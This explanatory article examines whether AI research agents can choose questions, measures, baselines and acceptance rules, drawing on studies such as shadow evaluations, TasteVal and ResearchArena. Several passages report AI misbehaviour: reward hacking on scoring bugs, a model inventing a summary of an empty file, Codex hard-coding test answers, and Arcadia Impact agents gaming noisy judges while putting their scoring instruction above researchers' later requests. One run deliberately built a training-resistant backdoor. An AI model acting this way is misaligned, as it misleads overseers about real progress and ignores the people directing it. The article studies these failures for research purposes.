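# Whether AI systems can set the right goals and success criteria in specialist research

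## The parts of a research goal

An AI research agent is a program, built around a large language model, that writes code, runs experiments, reads the results and writes them up. Most agents work towards a goal that a person has set, such as making a program faster or raising a score on a test. In research, someone usually also has to choose what to measure, what to compare it with and what result would be good enough to believe. Specialists in every field have standards for these choices but seldom write them down. An agent that is good at reaching set targets may not be able to make these choices well.

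A research goal has four parts: a question, a measure, a comparison and an acceptance rule. The question is what the researcher wants to know. The measure is the quantity used as evidence to answer it, such as test accuracy or running time. The comparison is between that quantity and another, usually one from a baseline. A baseline is the existing method or condition that the new one has to beat. The acceptance rule defines which results count as a success.

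### One claim, four choices

Machine-learning researchers often claim that a new training method improves a small model's accuracy. This claim specifies none of the four parts of a research goal, though it sounds complete.

One part of a research goal is the question to be answered. A researcher may care about small models because they have to run on a phone, or only because experiments on them take little compute and might predict how a method behaves in large models. Whether a method helps small models and whether it helps large ones are separate questions that can have different answers. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) compared optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's internal numbers (its parameters) during training, and found that the advantage of the newer ones shrank as models grew.

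The measure needs a test set and a set time for taking the measurement. Wen and colleagues showed that two optimizers can change rank during training, so measuring halfway through can favor the wrong one. The measure also needs a suitable unit. In Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes, entrants compete on prediction error per byte of text. According to Runpod, a cloud company and partner in the contest, this unit prevents entrants from improving their score merely by changing the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model. Many research questions have no such measure. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) sorted 100 research tasks and found an explicit objective in 30 of them. In the other 70, the agent gets no feedback from its environment on whether it is getting closer to the goal.

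The choice of comparison alone can determine the answer. Developers of new optimizers had claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW, the standard choice. Wen and colleagues carefully tuned every method, including AdamW, and the speedup fell to 1.1 times for models of 1.2 billion parameters. Three months later, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reported a speedup of about 1.4 times for some of the same optimizers, on a similar setup and at similar sizes, using a different rule for carrying settings over from small models to larger ones. Both teams were competent, but they disagreed about what counts as a well-tuned method, and the size of the speedup depended on that.

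The last part is the acceptance rule. A small gain may be luck, because two training runs that differ only in their random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training) end at slightly different accuracies. Parameter Golf's written rule requires a new record to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats (a unit of prediction error), with enough runs to show significance at p < 0.01. According to Runpod, three runs are typically enough.

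The organisers of contests like this one make all four choices before anyone starts. Another such contest is the nanoGPT speedrun, a community benchmark by Keller Jordan. Entrants to its optimizer track train the same 124-million-parameter model on the same data, may change little besides the optimizer and its settings, and try to reach a fixed error in as few steps as possible. A result has to exceed a threshold for statistical noise. The company Prime Intellect gave this task to two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for two weeks and about 10,000 training runs. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, with Claude Code reaching 2,930.

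### What an agent is, and what its training rewards

A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. It becomes an agent when other software, called the harness, runs it in a loop with tools, so that it can execute a command, read the result and act on it. The harness supplies the tools, memory and instructions, and controls when the model runs again. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree: a system is more of an agent the more complex its goals are, the less supervision it needs and the more the model itself directs what happens next.

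Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent therefore tests the model and the harness together. The distinction matters for research goals because a harness can supply part of a goal in ways that are easy to miss. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write follow-ups to scientific papers and found in early trials that the agents often quit before finishing. They had the harness relaunch each agent up to five times to review its work, so some of the persistence in their results came from the harness rather than the model.

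Much of the recent training of such models is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. *ReSyn* (2026) sets out the basic procedure. Each task pairs a question Q with a verifier V, a program that judges answers. The model produces several candidate answers a₁, …, a_G. The verifier gives each one a reward

r_i = V(a_i),

which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model so that passing answers become more likely. In software tasks the verifier is a test suite, and a pass counts as having solved the problem, as Gui explains in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026). The reward depends on V alone. It is the same whether the model solved the problem or slipped past the check. And because V arrives with the question, the model earns nothing for working out what V ought to have been.

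A test suite is a proxy, a measure that stands in for something of value that is harder to observe. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives other examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence. The trouble with proxies is older than AI. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, of monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. Goodhart's law now usually takes a shorter form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A car dealer who pays staff by the number of cars sold will sell more cars, some of them at a loss. (The mathematics of why this happens belongs with the study of optimisation.)

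In AI systems, this takes the form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the given measure in a way that defeats its purpose. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a batch of small jobs, including an article to summarise, but left the article's file empty. They also told the models that a program would loosely check that every job had an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, found the file empty, read the checking program and made up a summary of the missing article.

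The same team compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning. The later version of each pair gamed its task 32% to 170% more often, and the increase was far larger in coding tasks than in others. Part of the increase may reflect greater competence, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat. The pattern looks similar in research work, where *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that when agents depart from standard solutions, shortcuts that exploit the particular evaluator are substantially more common than new approaches that hold up.

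### Following, inferring and setting a goal

Suppose a researcher gives an agent the new training method and a script, and tells it to get the small model's test accuracy above 71%. The agent trains the model with thirty random seeds and reports a run that scored 71.2%, which meets the goal as stated.

Suppose the researcher had asked only whether the new method helps. A specialist who asks this also expects the old method to be tuned as carefully as the new one, both to get the same data and computing time, and several seeds to be run and all of them reported. To infer the goal, an agent has to supply these requirements without being told them. The agent with the thirty seeds would fail to meet them, although every number it reported was true.

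In a third version, the researcher hands over the method and asks what would be worth finding out about it. The researcher has no intended answer, so the agent has to set the goal itself. It must decide whether accuracy, training cost, or the drop in performance when someone picks poor settings matters most. If it settles on accuracy just because the script prints it, it hasn't really chosen a goal, however carefully it then runs the comparison.

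*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that diverged between the first ability and the second. The researchers gave Claude Code and Codex three runs each to write a program that recognises Quranic verses in noisy speech transcripts, keeping any change that lowered an error score. The score came from recordings the agents could see, and the failure report printed the correct verses. Codex averaged an error of 0.007, against 0.078 for Claude Code, but largely by memorising. Its final programs contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. The instructions did not forbid this. The researchers write that the two agents "inferred two different implicit specifications from one explicit one".

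Askarbekuly and colleagues then repeated the experiment, but held back some recordings, stopped printing the answers and told both agents about these changes. The memorising stopped. On the held-back recordings, Codex did better than Claude Code at finding and separating verses (an error of 0.085 against 0.121), though one of its runs mistook ordinary speech for recitation. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the first experiment that Codex was a poor engineer. Three runs on one task are also too few to show that Claude Code's restraint comes from its developer's stated aims, although Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* does say that helpfulness should not mean "naive instruction-following". Askarbekuly and colleagues decline to read their result as a trait of either agent.

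Models are inconsistent at inferring unstated requirements, even in ordinary use. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) removed requirements from prompts and found that models still met 41.1% of them on average. They did much worse on conditional requirements, which apply only in certain cases, and changing the prompt could alter which requirements they guessed. The models are now old and the tasks were not research, but many of a specialist's standards are also conditional, such as retuning the learning rate if the optimizer changes.

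Models can also know what somebody wants without acting on it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, reports that models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code. The same models showed awareness that users would not want this and disavowed cheating when asked, so they would have scored well on a questionnaire about good research practice.

An agent can also propose a good research aim but fail to follow explicit rules. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who had written those papers to review the results. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. Yet according to the team's essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they found some of the directions the agents proposed impressive. The agents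 soon dropped those directions because of poor or synthetic data. They also broke explicit rules on exploration time and paper length. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, but the results suggest that proposing a good aim and following rules are separate skills.

The design of a test therefore determines which ability it can measure. Lee and colleagues told agents every condition their papers had to meet, and none of the 135 submissions met them all. This is evidence about how well agents carry out a stated goal, but not about whether they would have thought of the conditions themselves. The speedrun record has a similar limit. Prime Intellect's agents did not always retune the learning rate before judging a new optimizer, and may have rejected good ideas as a result, so the record gives some evidence about inference. But nobody asked the agents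 whether the number of steps was the right thing to minimise.

### Standards that nobody wrote down

A field standard is what competent specialists in a discipline would require of a piece of work, whether or not it is written down. Specialists learn much of it through apprenticeship. For example, a supervisor asks a doctoral student how a result varies across seeds, and the student includes error bars from then on. In a smaller example, Prime Intellect's staff thank Keller Jordan for a reminder to check results against the noise floor and remove useless components early on. The competition's rules already included the noise floor, but an experienced person knew when to check for it.

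Peer review enforces standards but doesn't record them very well. Referees object to particular papers, often in confidence, and readers see the published version. Reviews are also an unreliable guide to what a field believes. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* cites poor reviews in AI and mismatches between reviewers and papers as the reasons its team went to the original authors instead.

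Conventions also differ between disciplines. Particle physicists claim a discovery at five standard deviations, which means that a fluctuation that large would have roughly a one-in-3.5-million chance of occurring if there were no effect. Psychologists and medical researchers have long used a threshold of one in twenty, while pure mathematicians require a proof. Each convention makes sense given how hard data are to collect in that field and how many false alarms it has had, but an outsider could not work out the threshold from the research question alone. When Lee and colleagues built their benchmark, they had to ask each scientist what a successful follow-up would have to show, because there was nowhere to look it up, especially for the newer papers.

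### What "reliably" means

An agent's reliability at setting goals is how often a specialist would accept its choices over many independent tasks. The best result shown doesn't measure that rate. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds three times in four. The chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found a similar gap in practice. One agent completed about 78% of its tasks at least once in ten tries, but only about 36% of them all ten times.

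Retrying a task helps when there is a way to identify the successful attempts. Kapoor and colleagues recount that AlphaCode, an early programming system, went from nearly 0% to over 15% accuracy with 1,000 retries, and they show that retrying until the tests pass can match elaborate agents. But a badly chosen baseline doesn't make a test fail. The rate has to include tasks where nobody checks the choice, because a poor choice there affects the conclusion uncorrected.

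Someone handing over a research project also needs the agent to be consistently right, which a consistency score alone does not show. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that fails every time gets a perfect 1. The score is still useful, and the paper deliberately keeps it separate from capability. The success rate itself is often hard to recover from published work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) examined 24 systems and found that 67% disclosed how many attempts were made and how the reported ones were chosen. For the remaining third, a reader cannot tell whether a result is typical or the best of many attempts.

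## Turning an open question into a testable aim

To make a broad research question testable, a researcher first proposes a hypothesis specific enough to be false, then designs an experiment whose result should depend on whether the hypothesis holds. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring research judgment in language models, describes designing the experiment as finding ways to measure the variables and choosing experiments that can distinguish between rival hypotheses.

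Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and several colleagues worked on an open question about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. TabPFN takes rows with known answers alongside new rows and predicts the missing answers in one pass, with no further training. If the new rows come from a different population (say, a hospital has begun to see older patients), its accuracy can fall without warning. The researchers wanted a detector that raises an alarm when this happens but not when the data change harmlessly. One hypothesis might be that the model's attention to the known rows shifts when accuracy drops and otherwise stays steady. To test it, someone has to find data with both harmful and harmless changes, pick existing detectors to beat and decide how many false alarms a user would tolerate.

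The quality of the test also determines how much a failure means. Let the power of an experiment be the probability that it detects an effect that really exists, and let α be the probability that it reports an effect that doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a negative result multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by

(1 − power) / (1 − α).

Suppose a researcher thinks a hypothesis is as likely to be true as false, and the significance threshold (α) is 0.05. If an experiment with 90% power comes out negative, the probability that the hypothesis is true falls from 50% to about 10%. If the power was only 20%, it falls to 46%. A negative result from a weak test therefore gives hardly any reason to abandon a promising idea, although it looks the same as a negative result from a strong test.

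### Two questions from unpublished papers

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents two questions, one of which was Nguyen's. They used a method they call shadow evaluation, in which an agent attempts the central question of an unpublished paper and the researchers who wrote the paper review the attempt. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem. The team also considered blind peer review too erratic. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

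The other question, from David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute and colleagues, was whether a researcher can break a language model's persona down into traits and control each trait by changing the model's weights. Personas are the stable patterns of behaviour that language models often show. The question came with a list of deliverables: a method, evidence on whether the traits vary independently, and at least one test of a behaviour that the training had not targeted.

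The agents therefore had to choose the hypotheses, data, measures and comparisons, but didn't have to find a question. Unlike the agents that Lee and colleagues tested, they also had to judge for themselves when the evidence was good enough for a NeurIPS paper.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credit for GPUs (the chips that run such experiments), its own virtual machine and access to the web. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set budgets they thought sufficient. During the runs, people intervened only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline from five days to six and ask for a more readable final draft.

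Africa gave the personas paper a 2 (reject) on NeurIPS's scale of 1 to 6, and Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper a 1 (strong reject). The personas agent used five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. Africa objected that these looked hand-picked and that the main measure might be circular. The agent trained the model on text typical of a trait, then scored the trait by counting words from a list associated with it, so a model could score well by picking up vocabulary alone. Africa also thought that the small training sets, some of them written by the agent, largely explained why it failed to produce the harmful behaviour it was trying to study.

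The TabPFN agent tried several of the model's internal signals, then concluded that no internal signal could improve a detector. Nguyen called this "a huge leap" from a few failures. Instead of the detector it had set out to build, the agent recommended one that used only the model's outputs, which Nguyen recognised as an existing method or part of one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this detector scored 0.76 on changes the agent had created artificially and 0.60 on real changes.

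### Giving up too early

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. Both agents began with a competent literature survey, and their first hypotheses resembled the original authors' early ideas. The personas agent had budgeted about 42 hours for exploration and planned to compare three methods, but after five hours it had some basic positive results from the first and dropped the other two. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left. The team had noticed the same haste in pilot runs and had added a rule against starting to write before hour 48, but a subagent (a second copy of the model, working for the first) could waive the rule by rating the exploration as sufficient.

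These early tests were weak in the sense defined above. They used small datasets that the agents had put together by hand or generated, and the TabPFN agent used data with real changes only in a final set of experiments. Both agents also started with their most ambitious hypothesis and worked down. That order is especially harmful when tests are weak, because each false negative eliminates the best remaining idea and the agent ends up with the least interesting one. However, Nguyen confirmed from experience that the internal signals the agent tried don't work, so those negative results were probably right and the mistake was to generalise from them.

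Each agent could send its paper to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a subagent that saw only the finished PDF. The subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Its reviews contained many of the human experts' main criticisms, including that the traits were hand-picked, but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents gave both about the same weight. They usually responded by narrowing a claim or adding a caveat, which disclosed the faults without fixing them. Africa noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

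The personas agent did run stronger experiments when its reviewer demanded them. One of these, a comparison with a rival method on an equal training budget, overturned the paper's main claim. Near the end, the agent also risked nine hours on a new method, which failed. But neither agent went back to exploring, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

One of the outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, ran the same tool on 200 papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference. They judged that its reviews favoured accepting 76% of the papers the conference had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. An agent that stops work once such a tool recommends acceptance will often stop too soon.

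Besides the small sample, the design may have contributed to the failures. Each agent had to submit a paper and could not report that it had no good answer, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its sweeping negative claim. The bug in OpenClaw also forced the harness to restart the agent's session fourteen times in the TabPFN run and five times in the other, and the agent lost some context each time. To find out whether the harness had caused the problems, the team reran the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent did better at finding a dataset with real changes, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on moving between hypotheses, which left little for scaling up the one it chose. Its experiments were underpowered too.

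The reviewers knew they were judging an AI's work, and they also had their own answers in mind. Africa remarked in a side comment that the agent's paper missed the point of the original, which was partly to build a space of traits that developers could search when training future personas. The agent could hardly have inferred that purpose, since the question it was given did not mention it. But Africa left the remark out of the formal review, and the objections in that review, such as that the measure was circular, don't depend on preferring the original approach.

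Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. They brought in coauthors with other views and, before the runs, surveyed twelve collaborators, whose median estimate was a 30% chance that the agents would earn at least a weak accept. The logs show what the agents did much more clearly than why, and the coauthors still disagree about what went wrong. Some see a lack of creativity, others poor judgment or an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

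### Choosing a hypothesis within a field

Zhang and colleagues gave their agents even less to start from. Their test, ResearchArena, supplies the name of a computer science field, such as computer vision or operating system design, and short guidelines on what to hand in. The agent has to come up with the idea, run the experiments and write the paper. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code (from the Chinese company Moonshot) made three attempts each in each of 13 fields, producing 117 papers.

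The three agents were given the same fields but chose very different kinds of aim. Of Codex's papers, 87% were empirical studies and 13% proposed a method, while 79% of Kimi Code's proposed a method. Claude Code's papers were split evenly between the two, apart from a few benchmarks. A specialist would choose between a new method and a careful measurement based on the state of the field, but here the choice depended heavily on the agent. All three agents also wrote their experiments in Python, even for operating systems, where specialists would more naturally use a language like C.

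| Agent | Papers proposing a method | Empirical studies | Papers whose results did not match the agent's own files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 13% | 87% | 5% |
| Claude Code | 46% | 46% | 31% |
| Kimi Code | 79% | 10% | 77% |

Codex set modest aims and wrote honest papers, but it often presented them as pilot or feasibility studies that were too small to answer their own questions. Kimi Code set more ambitious aims but often didn't run the experiments it had planned. None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top conference, and the study ruled out computing power as the bottleneck. The models date from early 2026 or before, so the proportions may well have changed, but agents will probably still face a trade-off between an ambitious aim and one they can test.

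A much larger experiment ended in November 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the preprint, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv. For twelve weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents, about two-thirds of them on Claude models. The agents shared a preprint server and chat rooms and wrote 936 studies. People set the budgets and, according to Times Higher Education, selected broad research themes. The agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. The laboratories reported their own interventions, as Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* points out, so it is hard to be sure how strictly they kept to this division.

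Without human direction, the agents tended to choose small, familiar projects. According to the preprint, they clustered around "small open-weight models and incremental benchmark variants". The preprint looks most closely at continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. It compares the agents' 125 main studies on the subject with 166 papers accepted at major conferences. About 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, against 20% of the agents' studies. A fix that beat the strongest baseline appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies went no further than diagnosing a problem in a test environment that the agent itself had built.

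That comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because conference reviewers had already selected the human papers, partly for novelty, and nobody had selected the agents' studies in that way. A second comparison matched 202 agent studies with human preprints from the same months, and two Gemini models rated the texts with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored only 0.39 points lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. They scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 2.08 higher for keeping claims in line with the evidence. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints, so the advantage may be due more to the first laboratory's procedure than to the agents' judgment.

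The Gemini models also read only the text, and the experiment produced good evidence that text is not enough. One laboratory's agents founded a journal in the final week. When the agents refereeing for it went offline, the editor, also an agent, read the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious fault in each. In one, the program meant to verify answers just looked them up. In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, the code replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. All three texts described a hypothesis and an experiment that could test it, but the code tested something else.

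In a deliberate comparison of 16 flawed drafts with their corrected versions, text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of the drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions, because those versions openly disclosed the limitation. Another agent turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the studies' data. The headline conclusion was overturned by 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. The "major" label was therefore some guide to which criticisms mattered, but only running the code could show which major ones overturned the conclusion.

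The agents did report failures. Only 22.6% of the studies supported their main hypothesis, and negative results were cited as often as positive ones once they received equal credit. But of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed. The TabPFN agent made the same error. As the formula for negative results shows, a reader who doesn't know an experiment's power can't tell whether its failure is evidence of anything.

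### An aim fixed in advance

Agents look far more capable in a test that gives them the aim. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments on eight machine-learning problems. It separated this skill from programming by splitting the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, implements it, runs it and reports the numbers. The Coder may not suggest what to try next or fill in important details that the Researcher left out. The Researcher keeps choosing experiments until it has used 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, or five days have passed.

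Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who directed the same Coder on the same budget. The best attempt on each problem became the baseline. If C(s) is the computing time needed to reach a score s, then the basic comparison is

compute multiplier = C_expert(s) / C_model(s),

where s is the final score of whichever did worse. A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, on the seven problems it was willing to attempt. Its run cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert's. Its final results were only about 14% better than the experts', so the advantage was mostly in getting there sooner.

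The eight problems are secret so that the answers don't leak, but one unused problem is public. In it, the Researcher has to select 500 million tokens (pieces of text) from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, to train a small language model. The task fixes the model and the training program, apart from a few settings. It also supplies the validation data, the rules for a valid entry and the measure, which is the average prediction error with every language counting equally. Someone who started from the open question of what makes good multilingual training data would have to settle all of this first. They would have to decide, for example, whether Zulu, with 12 million tokens in the pool, should count as much as Mandarin, with 1.47 billion, and whether prediction error is the right measure if people will use the model to translate.

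TasteVal therefore tests how well a model pursues a given aim. The model has to form hypotheses about what will lower the error and choose which to test, which is a real part of research, but it never has to decide what would count as progress. Jaffe and Sherburn list the choice of worthwhile problems among the things they did not measure.

For four of the problems, they removed part of the aim by withholding the scoring method and the validation data, and told the Researcher only that a hidden score existed. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts had not worked under the same restriction. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data, whereas Opus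 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. The newer model seems better at inferring a measure that someone else has chosen. The ability to set a measure is harder to test, because there is no hidden answer to compare the model's choice with.

Even when given the measure, the models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions in advance, along with the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38,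 although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement.

Claude Opus 4.8, the model that wrote both rejected papers in the main shadow evaluations, was also tested as a Researcher in TasteVal. Its multiplier was 0.84, statistically indistinguishable from the best experts' level. The two tests differ in their subjects, harnesses and budgets, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the TasteVal result makes a general lack of experimental skill a less likely explanation for the rejections. By design, TasteVal uses problems with quick scoring and little noise, where one run usually provides a good deal of information about an idea. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to build their own tests, which were too weak to support the decisions the agents based on them.

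Judging which project deserves the effort is a separate skill. Anthropic tested it in August 2026 with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, the model had to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic estimates that human researchers would agree 77% of the time.

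## Optimising a measure that stands in for the real aim

Once someone has chosen a measure, an agent can try hundreds of candidates and keep the one with the highest score. Some of the apparent gain will come from error in the measure. Whether that matters depends on how large the errors can get and whether the agent can find them.

### When the error is ordinary noise

Let U be the true value of a candidate, such as how much a new training method really helps, and let M be its measured score. The two differ by an error e:

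M = U + e

Suppose that U and e are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero, so an average candidate scores 0. Someone who sees a score of m wants to know the expected true value, written E[U | M = m]. For jointly normal quantities with mean zero, this is a straight line through the origin with slope Cov(U, M) / Var(M), the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the one observed. Because U and e are independent, Cov(U, M) is just Var(U), and Var(M) is Var(U) + Var(e). So

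E[U | M = m] = m · Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(e)).

If the true value and the measurement error have equal variance, a candidate that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, the candidate is on average 1 point better. The rest of the observed gain is luck, and would on average disappear if someone measured the candidate again with independent error.

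In this simple case, further optimisation still helps. A search that raises the best score from 4 to 6 raises the expected true value from 2 to 3, so the agent overstates its progress but is right to prefer the higher score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this regressional Goodhart and gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Anyone who knows the two variances can correct for the overstatement by discounting the score.

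### When the search finds the errors

Normal distributions have thin tails, so very large errors almost never occur, but faults in a scoring program can make them more common. Suppose true value and error each have variance 1, but one candidate in a thousand also triggers a bug that adds 10 points. A candidate that scores 3 almost certainly hasn't triggered the bug, and its expected true value is 1.5. At a score of 10, the bug is almost certainly responsible, and the expected true value is 0, the average for all candidates. An agent that stopped searching at 3 would therefore do better on average than one that continued until it found a 10.

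*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version of this. Suppose the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. Then, as the score required of a candidate rises without limit, its expected true value approaches the overall average, because an extreme score is far more likely to come from an extreme error than from an extreme true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that score and true value are even negatively correlated among the top scorers if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true value's.

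These results assume that the error is independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and found that the kind of effect stays the same when both tails are thin. The models also draw candidates at random, which is a more serious departure from research practice. An agent can read the scoring code, study its past scores and choose its next attempt accordingly, so it may find within an hour a bug that only one random candidate in a thousand would trigger. *Embedded Agency* calls it extremal Goodhart when optimisation leaves the range in which the measure and the goal are correlated. This is harder to anticipate than noise, because the measure may have worked well on everything anyone had tried before.

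### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Arcadia Impact's AI alignment team, which works on making AI systems act as people intend, gives some of its research to agents. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes three of the team's runs. Four to six Claude agents usually worked in parallel for about 16 hours, with a description of the scoring measure. They could read one another's submissions, and a leaderboard ranked every submission by a held-out evaluation.

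The team also copied agents' conversations partway through and asked the copies what their goal was and whether they would act differently without a competition. A model judge then rated how well the stated goal and the agent's behaviour matched the researcher's intent. A low rating is better used as a reason to read that part of the log than as a finding, because an agent could lie in these check-ins and the question about competition is leading.

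In one run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of invented concepts (a colour, an animal and a shape that belong together, for example) so that it could fill in a missing member. The score was accuracy on unseen data, as long as the model stayed coherent. The score rose steadily, and a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. The team used the agents' check-ins to find behaviour the researcher had missed. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had started optimising directly against the held-out score, and a third had spent more than ten submissions in a row exploiting chance variation in it. The third agent explained in its check-in that the final ranking counted each agent's best result, and that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition. None of this spoiled the run as a whole,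 which may be why the researcher didn't notice. The team suspects that people who already have an impression of a run tend to ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find.

In another run, the agents had to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. It had to survive later training without making the model less capable. Their score measured how much of the backdoor remained after a fixed course of extra training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, so the measure could no longer distinguish a good method from a better one. The agents then designed harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to make the backdoor last. When the team repeated the run with one agent fewer, the agents again noticed the problem and built stronger tests.

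The team calls this by far its most successful run, and thinks the agents could pursue the task's real aim because there was no score left to raise. The run is also some of the better evidence that agents can set a measure. But the aim was unusually clear. Someone who wants a backdoor to survive training can make the test harder by training more intensively. A researcher asking what makes a good personality trait for a model has no such obvious next step.

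In the last of the three, the agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing their opinions from Claude. Model judges scored the drafts. The agents worked out almost at once how the judges scored and noticed that identical text could receive 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. They chose to exploit this variation, and after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. When the same text is resubmitted, Var(U) is zero, so the formula above gives a true gain of zero however high the best score is.

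The researchers asked the agents to try something new, changed the weights in the score and offered a human-written draft as a fresh starting point. Each time the agents made a small adjustment, saw no benefit and went back to gaming the judges. They gave their original instructions to maximise the score priority over these later requests. Agents behaved in much the same way in a rerun with Claude Opus 4.8 in place of Claude Fable 5. One agent in the rerun, restarted without its memory of the contest, began collecting new data, but went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place.

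The team acknowledges that it had fixed the post's conclusion in advance, which may have suggested to the agents that misrepresentation was acceptable. The three tasks also differed in many ways besides their measures, so the runs can't show how much of the difference came from the scoring.

Another risk of shared leaderboards is that agents can learn shortcuts from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Vaid had planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

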